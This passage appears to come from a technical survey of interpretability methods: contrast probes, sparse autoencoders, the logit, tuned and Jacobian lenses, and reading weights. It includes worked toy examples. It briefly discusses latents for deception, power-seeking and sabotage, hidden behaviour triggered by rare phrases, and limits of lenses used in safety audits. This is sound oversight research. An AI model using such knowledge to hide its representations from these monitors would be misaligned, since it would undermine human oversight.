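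CCS also gave different results from different random starts, with a standard deviation of up to 16 percentage points on one dataset. To fix this, Schouten and Bloem look for directions in which the two activations of a pair cancel, relative to how much they vary. This problem has an exact solution, so the results no longer depend on a random start, and accuracy stays about the same. The change doesn't help if the most prominent contrast in the data is something other than truth.

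Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods on political statements that differ in both accuracy and leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when prompted to judge accuracy. The methods also had trouble with training sets made up almost entirely of correct examples and with questions that have no definite answer. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and combining several predictors helped only somewhat.

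CCS looks like the wrong test of unsupervised discovery, though. It searches for one property that the researcher has already named, and it needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. Without labels, nothing specifies which property the algorithm should find. It makes more sense to extract as much structure as possible and have people sort through it later, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders.

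### A sparse autoencoder by hand

An SAE turns an activation h into a sparse list z = σ(Uh + b) and rebuilds it as ĥ = Dz + c. In the basic design, training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

U has one row and D has one column for each latent. A latent's column in D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The term that adds λ to the loss for every unit of activity is called an L1 penalty. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making z sparser, by making the columns long and the entries of z tiny.

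Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features: French along (1, 0), dog along (−0.6, 0.8) and formal letter along (−0.6, −0.8). We assume that the SAE has already learned these directions as both the columns of D and the rows of U, that every entry of b is −0.5, and that c is zero. An English sentence about a dog produces the activation (−3, 4), which is five times the dog direction.

| Step | French | Dog | Formal letter |
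|---|---|---|---|
| Uh | −3 | 5 | −1.4 |
| Uh + b | −3.5 | 4.5 | −1.9 |
| z, after the ReLU | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 4.5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−2.7, 3.6), and the squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If λ is 1, the penalty is 4.5 and the loss is 4.75. The SAE identified the one active feature among three candidates in a two-dimensional layer, where PCA and ICA could have produced only two candidates.

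It works less well when the sentence is both in French and about a dog. Four units of French and five of dog give the activation (1, 4), and z comes out as (0.5, 2.1, 0). The right latents are active, but their values are far too low because the two directions partly cancel. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so their directions can overlap much less.

During training, gradient descent adjusts U, b, D and c to lower the average loss over a huge number of activations, without any labels for French or dogs. If training goes well, the SAE learns directions for these concepts because they let it rebuild the activations with the least activity.

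### Shrinkage, dead latents and the main variants

In the example, the dog latent has the value 4.5, although the sentence contains five units of dog. A value of 5 would give no reconstruction error but a penalty of 5, so the total loss would be higher than the 4.75 at a value of 4.5. When one latent is active with value z and the true amount is a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The penalty that makes the list sparse also makes every amount too small, an effect called shrinkage. Most of the variants address shrinkage, and some address other problems.

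| Variant | What it changes | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Charges for the total activity in z | Without a penalty, nothing keeps the list sparse |
| Gated | Uses one formula to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its amount, and penalises only the decision | Shrinkage |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty | Shrinkage, and having to find a suitable λ by trial and error |
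| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent, leaves amounts above it unchanged and penalises the number of active latents | Shrinkage, without forcing the same number of latents on every input |
| Matryoshka | Makes nested groups of latents, from small to large, each rebuild the activation alone | Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases |
| End-to-end | Puts the reconstruction into the network and trains on the change in the network's output | Latents spent on variation that hardly affects the output |

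Without a bias, TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 2 would both keep the dog entry at 5 and rebuild (−3, 4) exactly.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked for shrinkage in real SAEs. They kept the same latents active on each input and recalculated the activation values that would give the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, as you would expect if the penalty had pushed them down, but showed no such trend in TopK SAEs. One limitation of TopK is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, however simple or complicated. A variant, BatchTopK, holds only the average number per token constant across a batch.

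Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make latents easier to understand. Shi and colleagues report that Gated SAEs often needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for the same reconstruction accuracy. But people who rated the latents without knowing which design they came from found the two about equally easy to understand.

End-to-end SAEs show how much the training target matters. In one case Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single direction along which activations varied widely. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with its value from other inputs barely changed the network's output, except at the first token. An end-to-end SAE that also had to match later layers' activations had only two latents there. A drawback of training only on the network's output is that the latents differ from one random start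 to the next.

Dead latents are a separate problem. A latent gets no training signal from inputs on which it is inactive, so one that stops activating on any input usually stays inactive. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it was inactive across 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest SAE with about 12 million live latents.

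Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without precautions. To reduce this, they initialized U as the transpose of D, so that each latent starts out detecting the same direction that it writes. They also added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct, which gives the dead latents a training signal again. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

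Dead latents are also a problem outside language models. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which reports interpretable physical features in a weather-forecasting network, first tried an L1 penalty but switched to TopK because dead latents were hard to control. Even with TopK, the SAEs with the fewest active latents took much longer to revive their dead ones, and some never fully did.

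### Naming the latents and scoring the names

A trained SAE has thousands or millions of latents, identified only by number. To label one, researchers run a large collection of text through the network and find the passages that activate the latent most. A person or another language model reads them and proposes a description. If the top passages are about spaniels, vets and dog shows, the label might be "dogs".

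These passages contain many irrelevant words. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement that cuts each passage down to a short piece that still produces at least half of the original activity. The survey also describes labelling a latent by its effect on the output, which means applying the logit lens to its column of D and listing the highest-scoring tokens. The two kinds of label can differ, since a latent that is active on questions might raise the scores of words that begin answers. The survey cites recent work in which labels based on the output were more useful for explaining what a model writes.

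Labels need checking because it is easy to find an explanation that fits twenty examples. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automatic check in 2023. A language model uses only the label to predict how active the unit will be on each token of some test passages. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the unit's real activity.

Gao and colleagues showed that this score is too high for broad labels. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" scored well. Suppose a large text contains the word "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them in those two phrases. The label covers all 50 of the latent's active tokens, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is only 5% because the latent is inactive on the other 950. If the latent is active in most test passages, few of those 950 will appear in the test. The problem gets worse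 in larger SAEs, because their latents are more specific. Measuring precision properly takes a lot of compute, because the predicting model has to run on a large amount of text where the latent should be inactive.

Templeton and colleagues used a simpler test, asking Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a label fitted the text on which a latent was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They included weak activations as well as strong ones, which helps catch latents that fit their label only when strongly active. But the ratings cover only text on which the latent is active, so they can show that the Golden Gate Bridge is present when its latent is active, but not whether the latent misses other mentions of the bridge.

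Even a good score is weaker evidence than it appears. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A label can accurately describe when a latent is active even if the latent is not one of the network's own features.

### Scaling up

In 2023, SAEs were a technique for very small models. Anthropic's first well-known result came from a single-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on models people used. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues showed that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in production. Their SAEs had up to 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

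Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They measured how much of the model's ability survived when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation. On a common scale, where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means a perfect substitute, the SAE scored 98.2%. With this replacement, however, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The score is high because zeroing the activation is so destructive that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

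Most academics can't train anything of this size, so open collections have mattered a great deal. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, has more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, came out in December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe its JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, alongside transcoders. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a total of more than a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. The training also used the Matryoshka technique to correct some flaws in the first collection.

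Users still have to choose a dictionary size and a level of sparsity. The download page for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active at once. The team recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents for most purposes, with 30 to 60 active. These sizes are not estimates of how many features the model has.

### What the searches have found

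The most impressive latents respond to a concept in very different forms. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to images of the bridge. Many latents respond to the same idea in several languages. Some latents for security flaws in code are active on both vulnerable code and abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. A researcher building a probe for insecure code might well have used only code as examples.

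They also found latents for deception, sycophancy, bias and power-seeking. Artificially raising or lowering these latents changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels, which is better evidence than a description alone because it connects the latent to behaviour. The researchers cautioned that a deception latent is no sign that the model is lying, since a model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel about a liar.

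Gao and colleagues tested whether SAE latents matched concepts that people had already defined. They collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and measured how well the best single latent did on each. The latents did better than individual entries of the residual stream, and they kept improving as the SAE trained, although it never saw a label. This steady improvement suggests that searching for sparse structure finds concepts people recognise. A large dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance, but chance is a harder way to explain the improvement during training.

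Latents also have narrower effects than the raw entries. When Gao and colleagues removed one latent from the smallest GPT-2 model, the effect on the scores of upcoming tokens was concentrated on the equivalent of 10% to 14% of them. Removing a single entry of the residual stream gave a figure of 60%, about the same as a random change. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with the original neurons of Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-R1. The latents separated concepts better, and partly suppressing them allowed more precise control. These results make a good case for studying SAE latents rather than neurons, but none of these comparisons included a stronger baseline, a probe trained on the concept.

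Supporters can't promise that the search finds everything. Gao and colleagues say that, judging by random examples, many of their GPT-4 latents are still active on a mixture of unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete, and they found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before the concept gets its own latent. This is a problem for safety work because the most worrying behaviour may be very rare in the training text. A missing latent for sabotage could mean that the model doesn't represent sabotage, or just that the dictionary was too small.

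Nobody will read 12 million labels, so people tend to search them for topics they already have in mind. This brings back part of the limitation that unsupervised discovery was meant to remove. Searching is still much easier than building a probe for every topic, because the latents already exist and trying a new question takes almost no effort.

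## The case for decoding activations with the network's own output layers

Researchers need labeled data to train a probe, and they have to name SAE latents after finding them. A language model's unembedding matrix already turns vectors into words, and training has shaped the earlier layers to produce vectors that this matrix can decode. Supporters of direct decoding therefore think interpreters should try this matrix before building another decoder. The results are words, and nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

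The network applies its unembedding matrix only to the last layer's vector. Decoding an activation from a middle layer therefore requires a stand-in for the remaining layers. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each use a different stand-in.

### Skipping the remaining layers

Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector equals the activation h plus all the later updates:

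scores = W_U norm(h + later updates)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is a rescaling step that the network applies just before it. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

logit lens scores = W_U norm(h)

Decoding an intermediate activation with the network's own output layers gives the scores the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing. *interpreting GPT* finds that in GPT-2, some of the earliest layers decode to nonsense, later ones to words of roughly the right type, and still later ones to better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive".

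Decoding a network's intermediate activations with its own output layers won't necessarily work. A network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the unembedding matrix would then produce gibberish from any layer before the last. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Layers that only add to their input tend to keep the same coordinate system, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

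These are only tendencies, and the logit lens leaves out more updates the earlier the layer. In some networks it fails in most layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction over a large amount of text differed from the network's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By the same measure, the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

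Part of the problem is that the later layers' updates don't average out to zero. If these layers always add roughly the same vector, the network can come to rely on it, but the logit lens leaves it out. The directions along which activations vary also drift from layer to layer, and often change sharply at the end.

### Fitting a correction for each layer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both problems with a matrix A and a vector b at each layer:

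tuned lens scores = W_U norm(Ah + b)

The matrix A converts the activation to the last layer's coordinates, and b adds the average of the missing updates. Training starts from the logit lens, with A as the identity matrix, and adjusts A and b to bring the readout as close as possible to the network's final probabilities. The target is the network's output, so nobody has to label concepts. Belrose and colleagues add that a probe trained on correct answers can learn things the network itself hasn't learned, whereas this target doesn't reward the lens for doing so.

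For GPT-2's 1,600 dimensions, the tuned lens has about 2.6 million fitted numbers per layer, compared with 1,601 for a linear probe and 82 million for the SAE described earlier. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and consistently predicted text better. On one passage, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible predictions in earlier layers. A tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made by training LLaMA further.

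A lens that predicts the final output well may describe the activation badly, because it can produce the answer before the network has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this on a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens's top token is "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens shows only fragments such as "vah" until about 58%, then "Mars" and then "red". In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its learned bias b, which is the same for every input.

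### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the skipped layers with a measurement of how the final vectors change when the activation changes slightly. This measurement is a Jacobian, an m-by-m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes as entry j of the activation increases.

Attention moves information forward, so a push at position t can affect the final vector at t and at any later position. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of these:

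J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and prompts

Their 1,000 prompts are 128 tokens long and resemble the model's pretraining data. Calculating J for every layer takes one backward pass for each entry of the final vector. A backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find gradients. A network the size of GPT-2 would need 1,600 of them per prompt, but the calculation only has to be done once, because each layer's J then works for every activation at that layer. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output instead of the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

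The readout applies J and then the network's own output steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J is the lens vector for one token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with h, apart from the rescaling. The lens therefore provides a ready-made linear probe for every token in the vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a token's lens vector is also the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts.

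Including later positions matters because networks often retrieve information before using it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Models tend to retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", where it is very unlikely to be the next word, so a lens based only on the next word is unlikely to show it. According to Nanda, versions of the Jacobian lens without later positions scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

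In a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the network's general tendency to output a word with effects specific to how the concept is used in that prompt. Averaging over prompts helps isolate the general tendency, because it recurs across contexts while most of the prompt-specific effects do not.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its unembedding matrix assigns "cat" the direction (1, 0), "dog" the direction (0, 1) and "fish" the direction (−1, 0). We can ignore the rescaling step because it doesn't affect the ranking here. Between the layer we want to decode and the output, the network rotates every activation by a quarter turn, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

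The rotation turns the activation (3, 1) into (−1, 3), and the network outputs "dog". The logit lens skips the rotation and multiplies (3, 1) directly by the unembedding matrix, which gives "cat". The omitted update, (−4, 2), is longer than the activation.

The Jacobian of a rotation is the rotation matrix, so here the Jacobian lens gives "dog" even from one prompt. To see what averaging adds, suppose the later layers also use the dog information differently in two prompts. In a passage about what dogs chase, they add 2x to the first entry of the final vector, which promotes "cat". In a passage about a dog outside a fishmonger's, they subtract 2x, which promotes "fish".

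| Readout of (3, 1) | cat | dog | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | **3** | 1 | −3 |
| Jacobian from the chasing passage | **5** | 3 | −5 |
| Jacobian from the fishmonger passage | −7 | 3 | **7** |
| Average of the two Jacobians | −1 | **3** | 1 |

Each single-prompt Jacobian gives the word the passage leads to. The average leaves only the rotation, and "dog" ranks first. But averaging can remove only the uses that vary between contexts. If dogs led to cats in most of the prompts, "cat" would stay in the readout.

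### J-space

The lens vectors in this example are (0, −1) for "cat", (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "fish". There are more of them than there are dimensions, as in real models, so an activation has many possible descriptions as a sum of lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues narrow these down by allowing only a few vectors at a time, with no negative amounts:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

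They call the set of all points of this form the J-space and usually set k to 25 or less. If k is 1, the J-space of the toy network is three rays from the origin. Its closest point to (3, 1) is (3, 0), on the "dog" ray, and the remainder, (0, 1), lies outside the J-space. With larger k, the rays become cones. The J-space is therefore not a flat subspace, and it has no neurons of its own.

To choose k, the researchers kept adding lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a control set of random directions would. In the middle layers, the median k was about 25. Even then, the lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the random directions explained, so most of what an activation contains is outside the J-space. The decomposition also uses lens vectors as components of h, although they are directions for reading features out.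 As the French-and-dog example showed, the direction for reading a feature out is generally not the direction for writing it in.

Supporters can reply that the small part matters more than its size suggests, because swapping one lens vector for another often changes the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues go further and compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a small shared store whose contents are available to many processes at once, but you can use the lens without accepting this comparison.

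Lens vectors can also describe directions that another method found. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this with directions for a model's persona, by breaking a direction into a few lens vectors and by listing the tokens that score highest and lowest along it.

### What the lens shows in Claude

The most convincing readouts show intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 a few layers later and finally 49, matching the order of the calculation. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. For a Chinese prompt about the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" alongside the Chinese answer.

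Other readouts depend on what the user has asked the model to think about. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that "ERROR" appeared as Claude read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned, and that a protein's function appeared as Claude read its raw sequence. Researchers have also used the lens in safety audits.

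Striking examples are easy to select, so the systematic comparison is better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept, and checked how high each lens ranked it. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and large on arithmetic, translation, rhyming and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. You would expect this difference if predicting the output and reading intermediate steps are separate tasks. All the intermediates were single tokens, so the tests didn't cover concepts that no single token expresses.

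The researchers still describe the logit lens as very useful because it captures much of the same content in later layers. It is also the only one of the three that needs no data.

### Replications and reservations

The pattern appears in much smaller models. *J-Space* (2026) tried the logit and Jacobian lenses on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top concept from layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

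Nanda and two collaborators attempted a broader replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to calculate J. The lens recovered intermediates in translation and in misspelled words, and Nanda also counts word association as a success after looking through the examples. The early, middle and late layers were less clearly separated than in Claude. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda says could be due to experimental mistakes or a weaker model. The results support the method, but they don't show that every finding about Claude holds for other models.

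The replication also needed little data or compute. Gurnee and colleagues had found that a lens built from only ten prompts beat the other lenses, and Nanda's team used four prompts to build one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs. Nanda expects the lens to be good for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but poor for confirming them. It will miss some concepts and produce many false positives, partly because an average derivative is a crude estimate of a concept's direction. Nanda thinks SAEs probably capture more of the important concepts, but also many more unimportant ones.

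The lens depends heavily on the model's vocabulary, as one of the team's preliminary findings shows. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and several that mean roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the lens's output when the text was ambiguous. In one case, they appeared at an unexpected line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," and "song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, but that the lens can't show it because their vocabularies have no single token for it.

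In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, generalize the vocabulary problem by arguing that a model's workspace, if it has one, probably contains concepts rather than tokens. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a lens vector although they share a meaning, while "sheepdog" may have none. This makes it hard to measure how many concepts a model represents at once by counting active lens vectors. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, similarly think a count of 25 is too high because several tokens can describe one object or scene. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the readouts at any point, and only one or two in a single layer.

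### What a list of tokens leaves out

The lens works poorly for any concept that takes more than one token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers average the activations at the ends of these passages, subtract the average for the other words and multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This is nearly the formula given earlier for the best linear direction between two bell-shaped classes, so the template lens is a supervised method with examples written by a language model.

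The template lens can handle longer words. On a question that depended on photosynthesis, it found the whole word, while the Jacobian lens only got as far as "phot". But it sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose the word list. A further version, the oracle lens, replaces the list with a language model trained to propose short phrases. On some faulty code, one of its phrases, "delete keys while iterating", correctly identified the bug. However, the oracle lens requires training two extra models, so it loses most of the simplicity that made lenses attractive.

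Some concepts may have no short name in any language, and a longer word list won't help with those. A list of tokens also has no grammar, so you can't tell from "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a readout whether the model has linked the number to the spider. A sentence about a dog biting a man could give the same list as one about a man biting a dog.

Linearisation causes another kind of error. The Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes to an activation, but a network may respond to a concept only when that concept is strong enough. If a later neuron computes max(0, x − 2), its derivative is zero whenever x is below 2, so prompts in that range contribute nothing to the average, even though raising x above 2 would change the neuron's output. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they could not interpret some readouts, even in the middle layers, and they don't know whether the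 cause is noise, concepts without names or content they failed to recognise.

In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all the readouts are noise. The early layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that the average Jacobian can't translate, since they are furthest from the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. An empty readout at layer 5 of a 50-layer model is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

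Even in the middle layers, the lens can miss information that the network is using. To continue a passage with fixed-width lines, Claude has to keep track of the line's length. It broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed almost no numbers. When Claude was instead asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the readout while it was reading the same text.

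## The case for reading the weights

Probes, SAEs and lenses all interpret activations, so they can only show what a network represents on inputs that somebody has tried. If a network behaves differently when a rare phrase appears in the prompt, its activations will look normal until someone tries that phrase. The weights are the same for every input and determine what the network does on each one. Supporters of reading the weights argue that researchers should look for the algorithm there, and that a good enough reading would predict behaviour on untested inputs. Their best example is a network small enough to analyse completely.

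### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 + 60 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the other questions correctly too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The network had evidently found a general method, but we can't tell which one from its answers.

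The first clue was in the embedding matrix, which holds a vector of 128 entries for each number from 0 to 112. The researchers took a Fourier transform, which rewrites each entry as a sum of waves across the numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used just five, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full cycles over the 113 numbers. This pattern would not be expected if the network had memorised the answers.

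A wave of frequency k places the number a on a circle, at an angle of 360° × k × a / 113. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and the wrap-around at 113 takes care of itself because 113 steps make a whole number of turns. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

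Take 60 + 60 at frequency 14. The number 60 sits at 156.1°, which has a cosine of −0.914 and a sine of 0.405. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(A + B) = 0.836 − 0.164 = 0.672 and sin(A + B) = −0.741. The matching angle is 312.2°, which is also the angle of 7. The output weights then score every candidate answer, with C as its angle:

cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

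The correct answer scores 1, but one frequency isn't enough to pick it out. At frequency 14, the number 15 is only 3.2° from 7 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from all five frequencies. The table weights them equally, as the network roughly does.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
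| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The weights support this account in detail. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a 113-by-512 table that links every neuron to every answer. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt this table from ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of its size. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

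Knowing the method also let the researchers explain the grokking. They could measure how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each point in training. This reliance grew steadily well before accuracy on new questions jumped, which happened only when training removed the memorised answers. The network's accuracy showed no sign of this growth for thousands of steps.

The example is favourable to weight reading, because the researchers could recognise the mathematics of modular addition once they saw the waves. They also needed activations, not just weights, to confirm what the MLP neurons compute. An explanation of one network doesn't always apply to similar networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that other training settings lead to different mechanisms for the same task, and that simple MLPs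 use many more frequencies than one-layer transformers do. Theory may eventually reduce the work of interpreting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of how training produces Fourier features from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

### Multiplying matrices into readable tables

Multiplying weight matrices together also works for language models, although language has no simple formula to recognise. Elhage and colleagues used this method to interpret attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, then adds information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. Two matrix products describe these steps, and each is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The first product places the head's query and key matrices between two copies of the embedding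 matrix, and its entries show how strongly the current token attends to an earlier one. The second runs from the embedding through the head's value and output matrices to the unembedding, and its entries show how much attending to one token raises the score of another. For GPT-2's vocabulary, each table would have about 2.5 billion entries, and you can look up any of them without running a prompt.

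The tables can also predict a model's mistakes. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes a head that helps complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its first table links both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and its second links "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". But the second table does not depend on the current token, so the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The review also explains that mostly positive eigenvalues in the second table are a sign of copying, because they mean that groups of tokens raise one another's scores when the head attends to them. About 10 of the 12 heads in the model's single layer fit this description, whereas a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

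Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read SAE latents in a similar way. Multiplying the direction that a latent reads by the embedding matrix shows which tokens should activate it, and applying the logit lens to the direction it writes shows which tokens it should promote. By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "ice", though the exact share depends on the cutoffs. They tested the predictions by removing individual latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, removing a latent with a coherent group changed the predicted token's score more than removing one of the same size without such a group. The other latents may have effects that a list of tokens can't express, such as changing what the next layer attends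 to.

### Interference weights

Superposition makes these tables much less trustworthy. Take the two-dimensional layer from the SAE example, which stores French along (1, 0), dog along (−0.6, 0.8) and formal letter along (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose the network only needs to pass each feature on unchanged, and reads each one along its own direction. The table of connections between features is then the table of their dot products:

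| | French | Dog | Formal letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Dog | −0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
| Formal letter | −0.6 | −0.28 | 1 |

The −0.6 is in the table only because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, but someone reading the table would conclude that the network treats French as evidence against dogs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such entries interference weights. They are part of what the network computes, but they either have no effect on its performance or make it worse.

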